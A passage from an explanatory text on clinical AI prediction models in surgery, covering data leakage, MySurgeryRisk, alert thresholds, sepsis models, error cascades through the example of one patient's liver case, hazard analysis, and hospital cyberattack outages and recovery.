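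The prediction time determines which data the model can use. If a nurse takes blood at 7:30 and the laboratory files the result at 8:20, a live tool running at 8:00 will not have it. A researcher who later extracts every sample taken before 8:00 will include the result, so the model will have more information in the study than on the ward. Diagnosis codes can cause a worse form of this error, which developers call data leakage. After discharge, hospital staff may add "kidney injury" to the list of diagnoses for the whole stay. A model that uses this list to predict kidney injury has the answer among its inputs. It will look excellent on old records but perform worse in live use, when nobody has entered the code yet.

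Treatment can cause a subtler version of the problem. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients develop sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Doctors suspect it early and start antibiotics in 45 of the 50, and also in 30 patients who turn out not to have it. A rule that flags everyone on antibiotics would have a sensitivity of 90%, and 60% of its alerts would be correct. Few real alerts do as well, but this one would be useless because the doctors had already started treatment. Checking the timestamps would not reveal the problem, since the prescriptions were already in the record at prediction time.

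Developers can reduce leakage by saving each record as it stood at the time of prediction, or by running the model silently on live data. They can also restrict the inputs. The models in *Prediction of 30-day, 90-day, and 1-year mortality after colorectal cancer surgery*, a Danish study of 57,521 patients, used only data from before the operation.

### MySurgeryRisk: predictions from live records

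The University of Florida built MySurgeryRisk to carry out these steps automatically. *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Ren, Loftus and colleagues, 2022) describes a version that uses records from the year before an operation. It predicts eight complications, including kidney injury, sepsis and wound problems, as well as death within 30 or 90 days.

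*Building an automated, machine learning-enabled platform for predicting post-operative complications* (Balch, Ruppert and colleagues, 2023) describes the extensive preparation that raw records need. The software replaces the highest and lowest 1% of laboratory results with less extreme values, which removes typing errors but can also hide a real, dangerous result. It also converts categories such as the surgeon's identity into numbers that reflect how common complications were in each category. In the 2022 version, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, calculates the risks from 135 inputs. The platform exchanges data through FHIR and sends each risk to the surgeon's phone, with the three factors that contributed most to it.

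Ren and colleagues developed the models on 52,117 operations and tested them on 22,300 later ones. Accuracy fell slightly for most complications, including kidney injury, where the AUC went from 0.84 to 0.82. Surgeons estimated the risks in 100 cases before and after seeing the model's predictions, and their accuracy did not change significantly. For blood clots in the veins, the model's AUC was 0.92, while the surgeons' was 0.60 both before and after they saw its predictions.

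A second prediction at the end of surgery can include what happened during the operation. Balch and colleagues report that adding data such as blood pressure, heart rate and anaesthetic drugs raised the AUC for kidney injury only from 0.84 to 0.86, but raised sensitivity from 68% to 81%. This gain is a practical reason to pass operating-room data on to the ward.

Ren, Adiyeke and colleagues (2026), in *MySurgeryRisk Model Predictions of Postoperative Complications and Mortality*, rebuilt the system with 99 routinely collected inputs from 14 institutions in Florida. On 97,532 operations performed after those used for development, the AUC ranged from 0.92 to 0.95 for four outcomes: intensive care, mechanical ventilation, kidney injury and death in hospital. The most important input was the code for the main operation. Old records normally list the operation that was performed, but a live tool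 has only the planned one, so accuracy before surgery could be lower. The models were also less reliable for patients transferred from other hospitals, probably because details were lost when records moved between systems. Nobody has yet tested these models on data from hospitals outside the network.

### How many alerts are right, and where to set the threshold

A risk score with a high AUC can still produce many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 patients (5%) have a complication, an alert with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would correctly flag 40 of them, but would also flag 95 patients who have no complication.

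| | Complication | No complication | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Only 40 of the 135 alerts, or about 30%, are correct, because patients without the complication outnumber those with it 19 to 1. Ten patients with the complication never trigger an alert, so a patient without one may still have it.

Whether 95 false alerts are acceptable depends on what staff do in response. If a nurse spends ten minutes checking each flagged patient, the 135 checks take 22.5 hours, or about 34 minutes for each complication found. Many hospitals would accept that for a serious complication. If each alert leads to a CT scan, 95 patients receive radiation and contrast dye unnecessarily. A stricter threshold might reduce sensitivity to 60% and raise specificity to 98%. It would then produce 30 true alerts and 19 false ones, so 61%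 of alerts would be correct. The change would spare 76 patients a false alert but miss ten more complications.

A simple formula expresses this trade-off. Let B be the benefit of acting for a patient who would otherwise have the complication, and C the harm and cost of acting for a patient who would not. If a patient's risk is p, acting is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, so the threshold is:

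threshold = C/(B + C)

If the benefit of an extra blood test for a patient with early kidney injury equals the burden of 49 unnecessary tests, the threshold for testing is 1/(49 + 1), or 2%. If the benefit of a night in intensive care equals the burden of only four unnecessary nights, the threshold is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%. At a risk of 14%, Mrs Brandt should have the blood test but not the intensive-care bed. One prediction can therefore have several thresholds, one for each action. The formula only works if the probabilities are well calibrated.

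MySurgeryRisk instead sets each threshold at the point with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. For kidney injury, this gave a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 80%. Because only about 7% of patients had kidney injury, just 25% of those flagged had it. Fewer than 1% of patients died in hospital, and only 4% of those flagged for that risk died. The method gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as one of specificity, regardless of how many patients each represents. At these rates, it treats one missed death as equal to about 121 false alarms, and one missed kidney injury as equal to about 13. Those ratios come from how common the outcomes are, not from the burden of any action taken in response. Ren and colleagues propose that a high score should trigger advice on nutrition, exercise or the care of older patients. A score that is right for 4% of flagged patients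 may be acceptable for arranging a consultation with a dietitian, but not for cancelling an operation.

### The Danish study of colorectal cancer surgery

In a study by Rosen, Ose and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, doctors at Zealand University Hospital in Denmark used a model to predict whether patients would die within a year of colorectal cancer surgery. Nikitaras, Tsoti and Pramateftakis (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, report that the model was built from registry data on 18,403 patients. It placed each patient in one of four risk groups, and higher-risk groups received more intensive care around the operation. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025), this care included physical training and nutrition, and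 the tool also helped staff plan home visits and treatment after surgery.

The researchers compared 194 patients whose care followed the score with 806 who had received standard care.

| Outcome | Standard care | Care guided by the score |
|---|---|---|
| Severe complications | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Medical complications | 37.3% | 23.7% |

The rate of severe complications was 8.9 percentage points lower, which would mean one fewer for every 11 patients if the new care caused the whole difference. A rough calculation from these figures gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 15 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone. Readmissions fell by 35%. Based on short-term economic modelling, the university estimates that the approach could free up about 18,000 Danish kroner per patient.

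This was a before-and-after study, not a randomised trial, so other changes in care could explain part of the difference, as with the B-onic planning platform. The later patients may also have been healthier in ways not captured in the records. A larger study of the same design would still have these problems. Nikitaras and colleagues also point out that the study cannot separate the tool's effect from that of the accompanying care. Exercise and better nutrition might have helped just as much if surgeons had chosen the patients without the tool, or if every patient had received them.

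Even so, getting the model into use was an achievement. Per Pfeiffer, an oncologist at Odense University Hospital, notes in *Kunstig intelligens til at forudsige komplikationer efter kræftkirurgi*, a news item in the Danish medical journal Ugeskrift for Læger, that moving predictive models into clinical use has been slow and difficult.

The same group has planned a randomised trial that would isolate the effect of the score. MedPath's *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, a copy of the registration, describes a plan to enrol 1,600 patients at eight Danish hospitals. In one arm, the surgeon sees the model's estimate and suggested risk group, while in the other, the surgeon chooses the group without the model. The four groups cover a one-year risk of death below 1%, 1 to 5%, 5 to 15% and above 15%, and each group gets the same care in both arms. The surgeon can overrule the model but must record doing so.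 The trial had not begun recruiting as of the 2025 registry copy.

The trial's model has far fewer inputs than MySurgeryRisk. Its developers reduced about 15,000 variables to 12 that a surgeon can enter by hand. Entering them takes staff time, but the tool does not need a live connection to each hospital's record system, and the surgeon sees every value that goes into it.

The trial could still miss a real benefit because the arms differ only for patients whom the surgeon and the model would place in different groups. If the surgeon and the model agreed on 80% of patients, only about 160 of the 800 in the model's arm would receive different care. The trial also cannot show whether the exercise and nutrition programmes work, because both arms receive them.

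### Sepsis alerts and the Epic models

Sepsis alerts are among the most widely used AI tools in American hospitals. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released its first Epic Sepsis Model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Independent tests, the best known published in 2021, found that it performed poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. One suspected cause was that the model used antibiotics as an input, so it could score highly by recognising patients doctors were already treating.

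Epic released a revised sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust to its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold to detect 60% of sepsis cases.

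| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Threshold score | AUC | Flagged visits with sepsis | High scores followed by sepsis within 4 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 26% | 2% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 20% | 2% |

The revised model performed better at every site than the original, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But at least 74% of flagged visits were still false alarms. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts was correct than in Oregon because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. Thresholds varied so much that one hospital could not safely use another's. Michigan's threshold of 14 would have produced far more alerts at Emory than Emory's own threshold of 37.

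The last two columns differ because one counts visits and the other counts individual scores. When researchers count by visit, a high score on Monday is correct if sepsis develops on Thursday, even though a nurse who responds on Monday may find nothing wrong. When they count every score and require sepsis within four hours, only 2 to 4% of high scores are correct. Many of these scores are repeats for the same patient, so hospitals can reduce the number of alerts by silencing further ones for a period after the first. Wong and colleagues simulated a silence of eight hours. The risk is that a patient who gets worse during that time triggers no new alert.

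These patients had many different conditions, and most were not recovering from surgery. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, provide more relevant evidence. They ran the revised model silently at nine hospitals in the Mass General Brigham system, and their data included 9,704 admissions after planned operations. The results for these surgical patients depended heavily on the definition of sepsis:

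| Definition | Main use | Surgical admissions with sepsis | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | 210 | 0.84 |
| SEP-1 | Reports on hospital quality | 55 | 0.91 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 199 | 0.60 |

The performance of the same scores on the same patients ranged from very good to little better than chance. Surgery may make sepsis harder to recognise because it can raise a patient's temperature, heart rate and white-cell count. A hospital that wants an alert for its surgical wards should therefore decide which patients it wants to find, then test the model on surgical patients separately.

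Dutta and colleagues also examined whether the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. Doctors often order a lactate test when they suspect sepsis. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first lactate order, the AUC across all patients fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under the Sepsis-3 definition. This suggests that some of the model's apparent performance came from data recorded after doctors had become suspicious. However, a measure of precision also rose, so the restriction had probably changed the mix of patients too. Counting only predictions made before blood cultures or antibiotics made no difference, which is unsurprising because Sepsis-3 already times onset from one of those events.

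The comparison with doctors was more favourable in Wong and colleagues' study. They treated the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture as the moment of recognition, and found AUCs of 0.80 to 0.90. In the cases the model caught, its first high score typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before recognition, depending on the site. A few hours can matter in sepsis, but neither study measured whether the alerts improved patients' recovery.

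### How treatment changes the data

An effective alert can make an accurate model appear to overestimate risk. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 20% risk of kidney injury, so that 20 of them would have it under ordinary care. Doctors respond to the alerts with extra fluids and safer drugs, which prevent half the cases. Only ten injuries are then recorded, and anyone who checks the model's calibration against those records will conclude that it predicts twice the true risk.

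Retraining can turn this misunderstanding into harm. A new model trained on these records will estimate such patients' risk at 10%. If the threshold for extra care is 15%, these patients will no longer receive it, and the number of injuries will return to 20. The new model would accurately estimate the risk with extra care, but the hospital would be using it to decide who needs that care.

This may already affect MySurgeryRisk. The 2026 models overestimated the rates of ventilation and death among patients with predicted risks above 50%, and Ren and colleagues suggest that careful treatment of obviously sick patients could explain it. The available data cannot distinguish this explanation from an ordinary calibration error. The researchers plan to keep each version fixed for 12 months and retrain it annually. Retraining will help account for changes in patients and practice, but the next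 version will also be trained on outcomes affected by treatment.

Surgeon identity became the strongest predictor of kidney injury when the researchers added it to the model, though overall accuracy barely changed. They propose matching high-risk patients with surgeons who have the right expertise. If a hospital did this, its best surgeons would operate on its sickest patients and might therefore have more complications. A retrained model would then associate the best surgeons with higher risk unless it fully accounted for how sick their patients were.

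Alerts can also make their own predictions look correct. Under Sepsis-3, researchers identify a suspected infection from a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with failing organs, that patient may count as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct, even without an infection. This could have happened in Wong and colleagues' study, where the alerts were live, but the effect was probably small because the rate of sepsis was similar to earlier years. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

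A hospital that retrains its model should record every alert, who saw it and what they did. Developers can then try to estimate what the patients' risk would have been without the extra care the alerts prompted. This is difficult because doctors tend to treat the patients who worry them most, often for reasons that are not in the record. Randomly withholding some alerts would give a more reliable comparison, but this is ethical only while it is uncertain whether the alerts help.

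### Sensors after discharge

Nurses measure Mrs Brandt's pulse and temperature several times a day in hospital, but after she goes home, the next entry in her record may come from a clinic visit two weeks later. A smartwatch could fill part of this gap by recording her heart rate, sleep and daily steps. If she also wore it before the operation, software could compare her readings with her own normal levels. A fall from 4,000 steps a day to 500 would be more worrying than a steady 500 in someone who had never walked much.

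Sensors inside implants provide narrower data. A motion sensor in an artificial knee can record how far the joint bends and how the patient walks. The patient doesn't have to remember to wear it, but she also cannot take it off, so she needs to consent to the data collection before surgery. Poor movement could result from pain, infection, a loose implant or a week in bed with flu, so the surgeon would still have to examine her to find the cause.

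Missing and misleading data are more common at home than in hospital. A day without recorded steps could mean that Mrs Brandt is too ill to get up or that her watch is on the bedside table. Because her heartbeat is irregular, a wrist sensor could also miss weak beats, as a finger probe can.

False alarms accumulate with daily monitoring. Suppose an alert has a specificity of 99% each day, and errors on different days are independent. The chance that a patient without a complication gets through 30 days without a false alarm is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Among 950 such patients, about 247 would have at least one false alarm. The hospital would also need someone to receive the alerts at night and at weekends, with the authority to call the patient in.

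There is little evidence that movement data improve predictions, even in hospital. Balch and colleagues describe a test of motion sensors on 51 intensive-care patients, in which a model predicted which patients would die or enter a hospice rather than go home or to rehabilitation. The AUC was 0.73 with the patient record alone and 0.74 with movement data added. When the researchers first trained the model on a larger group of intensive-care patients, the AUCs were 0.83 and 0.92, but the confidence intervals overlapped widely because the test included so few patients. The patients were also under constant observation, so the test does not show how well such sensors would detect a complication at home.

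## How connected systems spread errors and fail

When a network sends Mrs Brandt's scan to five programs, any mistake in the scan reaches all five. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for linked AI agents in any industry, uses the term "cascading reliability failure" for an error that one agent passes on and the next accepts as valid input. Ordinary hospital software and the people who read its output can also accept errors and pass them on. Connecting systems also makes staff depend on shared records and images, and they can lose all of them at once.

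### Six hazards and their barriers

Connected systems can pass on data filed under the wrong patient. If a radiographer picks the wrong name from the scanner's list, the archive files another person's liver scan under Mrs Brandt's number, and the planning and navigation software processes it without an error message. Staff can check two identifiers, such as her date of birth and hospital number, against her wristband before the scan and again before the operation. The second check catches a file opened by mistake, but not a scan that was labelled as hers from the start. To catch that, someone has to compare the anatomy with her history. Surgeons have removed part of her bowel, so a scan that shows a complete bowel is not hers. Mix-ups may become more common when computers fail. During one cyberattack, laboratory staff reported more specimens with incorrect names and case numbers (Straw, Kumar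 and colleagues, 2026, *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*).

An outdated scan or plan is harder to notice because the name, format and general anatomy are correct. The software needs to check for a newer version each time someone opens the file.

Mismatched units and codes do the most damage when the result looks plausible. A weight of 154 pounds is 70 kilograms. If an export drops the unit, a dosing program may treat the number as kilograms and calculate 2.2 times the correct dose. A range check would accept the weight because some patients weigh 154 kilograms. Programs should reject a number without a unit and compare each new weight with the patient's previous one.

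A software update to another system can change a model's inputs even if nobody changes the model. Suppose the laboratory's new system sends haemoglobin results under a new code. Mrs Brandt's result is low, at 95 grams per litre, but the risk model searches for the old code, finds nothing and uses an average of 135 instead. Her estimated risk falls, and no error message appears. A scanner update could cause similar trouble by making images smoother than those in the outlining tool's training data. Hospitals can catch such changes by running a fixed set of test patients through the whole chain before and after each update. A daily count of missing inputs also helps. If the share of patients with no haemoglobin result jumps from 3% last week to 100% today, the code has probably changed.

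If the link to a ward alert system is lost, staff can take the lack of warnings to mean that nothing is wrong. Missing labels on surgical video can mislead in the same way. The alert system can send a signal every minute to confirm that it is working, and the ward's screen can show "not monitoring" when the signal stops. When the link returns, queued readings may all arrive together and look new, so each one needs to show when it was taken as well as when it arrived.

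When people copy AI-written text, others can mistake it for clinical fact. The clinic told Mrs Brandt to stop her blood thinner before surgery. A language model that summarises her record might write that she has stopped it, and a doctor might paste the sentence into an assessment. The anaesthetist would then assume a colleague had confirmed it, and Mrs Brandt may bleed heavily if she is still taking the drug. Record systems can label AI-written text, link each statement to its source and show which clinician, if any, has checked it. For a blood thinner, the most reliable check is to ask the patient.

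### One old scan in the liver case

Suppose the hospital postpones Mrs Brandt's operation by eight weeks and repeats her CT. The tumour has grown from 30 to 36 millimetres across, so its edge is 3 millimetres closer to the vein. The archive lists both scans as "CT liver with contrast", and an engineer builds the 3D model from the older one. The figures below are illustrative.

| | Old CT | New CT |
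|---|---|---|
| Tumour diameter | 30 mm | 36 mm |
| Tumour volume, treated as a sphere | 14 ml | 24 ml |
| Distance from tumour to vein | 5 mm | 2 mm |
| Predicted blood loss | 400 ml | 700 ml |

No component breaks down. The AI outlines the tumour in the old scan accurately, and the surgeon approves a sensible plan for a tumour of that size. The navigation system aligns the model with vessel branches that have hardly moved in eight weeks, so the registration residual is small. The blood-loss model uses the plan's figures for the tumour's size and distance from the vein, and predicts a loss of 400 millilitres.

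The surgeon now has a plan, an overlay and a blood-loss estimate that all agree because they come from one scan, though they may feel like three separate opinions. This is a shared-source error, an upstream fault that makes several connected tools wrong together. If the surgeon cuts along the vein as planned, the cut will be only 2 millimetres from the tumour instead of 5, which makes it more likely that cancer cells remain. If the surgeon notices the tumour's true size and has to remove part of the vein, the anaesthetist may not have enough blood ready.

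Only checks that use information from outside the old scan could reveal the error, so comparing the overlay with the plan would not. Planning software can search the archive for a newer scan when the engineer opens the file, when the surgeon approves the plan and on the morning of the operation. The radiologist's report on the new CT gives a diameter of 36 millimetres, which does not match the plan. Ultrasound during the operation measures the tumour as it is that day.

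A surgical plan could also have the safeguards that Gerlach and Fischer built into their device gateway. Each proposed change to a device has an expiry time, the version of the device data it was based on and a digital fingerprint of that data. The gateway repeats its checks at approval, and nobody can override an expired proposal. For a surgical plan, the scan would take the place of the device data.

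### How much agreement is worth

Small errors add up along a chain. Suppose Mrs Brandt's guidance depends on five steps: identifying the patient, choosing the scan, outlining the tumour, aligning the model and displaying it. If each step is right 98% of the time and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is:

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

If each of five steps were right 98% of the time and errors were independent, nearly one patient in ten would have at least one error, although each step looks reliable by itself. Catching four out of five errors at every step would raise each step's accuracy to 99.6%, and all five would be right for about 98% of patients.

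A second tool can act as a check if its errors are independent of those of the original tool. Two tools that are each wrong 10% of the time are then both wrong in 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%, of cases. Now suppose that 3 of those 10 percentage points come from a bad input that both tools share, such as an old scan. Both tools are wrong in that 3% of cases. In the remaining 97%, each tool is wrong about 7.2% of the time, which brings its total to 10%. The chance that both are wrong is therefore:

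0.03 + 0.97 × 0.072² ≈ 0.035

Joint errors have become three and a half times as common, at 3.5%, although neither tool is less accurate than before.

The surgeon needs to know how often the tools are wrong when they agree. On a yes-or-no question, such as whether the tumour touches the vein, two wrong answers always match. About one agreement in 25 is wrong when the tools share an input, compared with about one in 82 if their errors were independent. Agreement still has some value, since either tool alone is wrong one time in ten. But a third tool that used the same input would add very little. All three would be wrong in just over 3% of cases, and adding more tools could not bring that figure below 3%.

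AI systems can also fail together when the input is correct. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on 32 unusual patient cases. On average, two systems both passed or both failed in 74.4% of cases, and the figure would have been 66.8% if their failures had been independent. In nine of the 11 multiple-choice cases, most of the systems chose the same wrong option. In another case, all seven chose the right option even though three had misread the image. Some cases are harder than others for any system, and this benchmark concentrates on hard ones, so the overlap may be smaller in routine care. Even so, a hospital should not assume that a product from another company provides an independent second opinion.

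Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, apply this reasoning to a clinician and a language model. They argue that the model reduces error only to the extent that it fails on different cases from the clinician, and propose that each hospital measure the overlap between their errors on its own cases before introducing a tool. This test is sensible but would need to include faulty inputs. A surgeon and a model might make different mistakes on correct scans and still both be wrong about Mrs Brandt, because both would be looking at the old CT.

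Researchers disagree on what makes linked AI agents resilient. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026) argues that resilience depends on how the agents are connected rather than on how accurate each one is. It cites work in which agents sharing one pool of information were the most vulnerable to cascading errors, while decentralised arrangements contained local errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives a central role to the reliability of each agent. The arithmetic above supports both positions. More accurate steps make a long chain safer, but they cannot correct a false input that every tool uses. A patient's record resembles a shared pool, although findings about AI agents may not apply directly to hospital software. *Looking Forward* (2025) recommends checking conclusions by independent means so that they do not all rely on one data source. For Mrs Brandt,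 an ultrasound is therefore a better check than another AI analysis of the same CT.

### Finding hazards in advance

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, distinguishes between a hazard, which is a potential source of harm, a hazardous situation, in which people are exposed to that hazard, and the harm that results. In the liver case, the hazard is an outdated outline of the tumour. The hazardous situation arises when the surgeon relies on that outline to cut, and the harm is heavy bleeding or cancer left behind. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. If an old scan reached the operating room once in 500 operations, and one such event in ten caused serious harm, the probability of serious harm would be 1 in 5,000 operations.

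The manufacturer must decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and then reduce the risks it finds. Under the standard, the first choice is safe design, such as software that will not build a plan from an old scan when a newer one exists. The second is protective measures, such as an alarm. Warnings and training come last because they depend on people remembering them. The manufacturer then assesses the remaining risk and keeps collecting information once the product is in use.

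ISO 14971 leaves the choice of method for finding hazards to the manufacturer. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) examines a system part by part. For each part, a team lists how it could fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. Many teams rate severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the three ratings to set priorities. Here is an example with invented ratings:

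| Failure | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning software opens an old CT | 9 | 3 | 8 | 216 |
| AI leaves out part of the tumour's edge | 8 | 4 | 4 | 128 |
| Overlay disappears during surgery | 4 | 5 | 1 | 20 |

An automatic search for newer scans might lower the detection rating for the old CT from 8 to 2, and the product from 216 to 54. The products give only a rough ranking, because a rating of 8 does not mean exactly twice as much as a rating of 4. A team using FMEA can also underrate errors from a shared source. If the team counted the overlay as a check on the plan, it might rate the old CT as easy to detect, even though the overlay would repeat the error.

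System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts with decisions and commands instead of faulty parts. Analysts ask how each action could be unsafe. In the liver case, they might find these possibilities:

- Someone or something omits a necessary action. The software does not warn that a newer scan exists.
- An action is dangerous in the circumstances. The surgeon cuts along a line meant for a smaller tumour.
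- An action comes at the wrong time. The surgeon approves the plan before the radiologist has reported on the new scan.
- An action stops too soon or continues too long. The navigation system still shows the overlay after ultrasound has revealed a larger tumour.

The analysts then ask why a competent person would act this way. The surgeon believes the planned line fits the current tumour, and every screen in the room supports that belief. The analysts therefore require that the connected system as a whole not present a plan as current unless it has searched that day for a newer scan. STPA suits the liver case well because each component worked as designed. However, it does not estimate how often an unsafe action will occur, so the team still needs incident data or expert judgement to decide what to fix first.

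### What outages do to patients

Ransomware is malicious software that criminals use to block access to computer systems and demand payment. *Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) measured its effects on hospitals using claims data from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 or over. According to the abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), patient volume fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, in-hospital deaths rose by 34% to 38%. If 3 in 100 of these patients would normally have died, that would mean about one extra death per 100.

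The study's design makes it likely that the attacks caused the deaths. *Hacked to Pieces?*, an earlier version by McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay, covers 74 attacks on 163 hospitals from 2016 to 2021. The researchers found nothing that predicted when a hospital would be attacked, and they compared attacked hospitals with others in the same state but outside the local area. Patients who were already admitted had not chosen their hospital in response to the attack. Deaths rose most in severe attacks. The data cannot show which unavailable system contributed to a death, and the effect could differ in younger patients.

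Neighbouring hospitals took in most of the displaced patients, and the earlier version found no rise in deaths among those they admitted. Straw and colleagues, however, cite a result that at hospitals near an attacked one, the share of patients with cardiac arrests outside hospital who survived with good brain function fell from 40% to 4.5%. Both findings could be true, because cardiac arrest patients need treatment within minutes and are a small fraction of admissions.

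Straw and colleagues reviewed 59 studies of cyberattacks, searched health forums on Reddit, and identified 316 harms. In surgery, hospitals lost the use of scheduling software, operating-room imaging, preoperative notes and anaesthetic machines. Spinal surgeons without scans risked operating at the wrong level. Doctors could also miss that an older patient with a fracture was taking a blood thinner, a risk Mrs Brandt would also face. A hospital in Dax, France, cancelled operations because it could no longer trace whether its instruments were sterile. The catalogue shows the range of possible harms but not how common each kind is. Many entries describe risks rather than injuries, and 184 come from Reddit posts, which clinicians on the team screened for relevance.

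The Health Management Academy, a US membership organisation for health systems, counted 65 cyberattacks that disrupted care at American hospitals between January 2022 and September 2026. Of these, 58 forced staff to work on paper, and 28 led hospitals to postpone surgery, treatment or appointments (Van Alstin, 2026, *Cyberattacks on hospitals have disrupted patient care 65 times since 2022*). The true number is higher, because the count leaves out attacks on suppliers and attacks whose effects on care were not publicly reported.

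Disruption can last for hours or weeks. The University of Mississippi Medical Center closed its clinics and cancelled elective procedures after a ransomware attack in February 2026, according to Associated Press' *Mississippi hospital system closes all clinics after ransomware attack* (2026). Staff used paper charts for nine days and had no Wi-Fi or phone lines, News From The States reports. On 26 October, the University of New Mexico's health system cancelled scheduled surgery for the rest of the day after a cyber incident but reopened its hospitals that evening, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Incident Forces UNM Health to Cancel Surgeries, Divert Ambulance*. After an outage began on 8 November 2026, Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire cancelled radiology and laboratory visits through the end of the month, along with some major elective operations, according to The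 Keene Sentinel's *A 'cyber incident' is disrupting services at Monadnock Community Hospital* (2026). Without blood tests and scans, a surgeon may be unable to prepare a patient even if the operating room is working.

Outages can also happen without an attack. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2024) reported that day that the effects ranged from almost none to delayed, diverted or cancelled procedures. Some emergency call centres also went down, and hospitals had to restore systems manually. The AHA gave no totals, so its report cannot be compared with the ransomware study. In 2026, a network failure at Mass General Brigham in Boston left more than 12 hospitals working on paper. One patient who had recently had surgery could not move to a recovery centre because staff could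 not complete the electronic documents, according to WHDH's *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026).

A supplier's problem can delay surgery in a hospital whose own computers are working. An attack on the device maker Stryker on 11 March 2026 disrupted its ordering, manufacturing and shipping. Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) reports that the company's devices remained safe, but that some operations with implants made for individual patients had to be rescheduled because of delays.

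### Fallback and recovery

Hospitals can limit the spread of an attack by separating operating-room equipment from office computers, restricting what each account can do and keeping backups disconnected from the network. Stryker says several of its products are safe because they are separated from its corporate systems in this way. Surgeons still need a way to work if these defences fail.

If an outage starts before the first cut, Mrs Brandt's surgeon can usually postpone the operation. If it starts later, the team has to finish with whatever is in the room. The room should have local copies of her current CT and plan, an ultrasound machine that works without the network, and a printed sheet with her blood group, allergies and drugs. Phones may also fail, as they did in Mississippi, so someone must be available to carry samples and results. O'Keeffe argues that surgeons must maintain their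 manual skills because one who cannot operate without a dashboard is dangerously dependent on it.

An offline mode may preserve only part of a device's function. Stryker's SurgiCount and Triton systems, which help teams count surgical sponges and measure blood loss, can run without Wi-Fi for up to 30 days, but without real-time notifications or a connection to the patient's record. A nurse would therefore have to report the blood loss to the ward. Staff can also carry plans to Stryker's Mako surgical robot on a flash drive. Carrying files by hand makes it easier to load an old version, but automatic checks display an error if the plan does not match the expected one.

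Screens should show how long ago data was measured. A heart rate may be out of date after seconds, while a CT may be usable for weeks. For scans, the screen should also show whether a newer one exists, because Mrs Brandt's old CT might still pass a 12-week age limit.

Version locking prevents unexpected changes to a model's inputs. The hospital approves a combination of software versions and blocks changes to any of them until staff have tested the new combination. But delaying a security update can leave the hospital open to attack. One compromise is to lock the clinical models and data formats but install security updates promptly, starting with a few computers. This could contain a fault like CrowdStrike's, provided the supplier lets the hospital control the timing.

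Recording versions also helps reviewers investigate failures. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026) proposes reviews of AI failures modelled on the meetings where surgeons reconstruct how bad outcomes happened, to learn from them without assigning blame. It points out that ordinary safety reports are not designed to preserve an AI tool's inputs, outputs, logs and version. Without these, reviewers of Mrs Brandt's case could not tell whether the AI had outlined the tumour badly or had outlined it correctly on the wrong scan.

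After an outage, staff need to check equipment and data before they rely on them again. *When all computers shut down* describes a hospital that stopped elective surgery after a cyberattack until staff could be sure that the ventilators, intensive-care monitors and operating rooms were undamaged. To check the data, staff can send a made-up patient's data through all the connected systems and compare the results with those from before the outage. They also have to enter the paper records with the original times. If a nurse enters Mrs Brandt's 2 p.m. blood loss at midnight and the software uses the time of entry, it may trigger a ward alert for new bleeding.

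Hospitals should practise all this in advance. *Resilience against IT attacks in hospitals* describes an exercise in which the crisis team of a German university hospital responded to a simulated ransomware attack. The researchers knew of no earlier exercise of this kind at a large German hospital. Such an exercise tests decisions and communication, but not whether the backups work. To test the backups, technicians need to restore them on separate computers and time the work. The hospital needs a better plan if restoration takes longer than its paper forms would last, for example nine days when the wards have enough forms for two.

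## Approval, incident reports and legal responsibility

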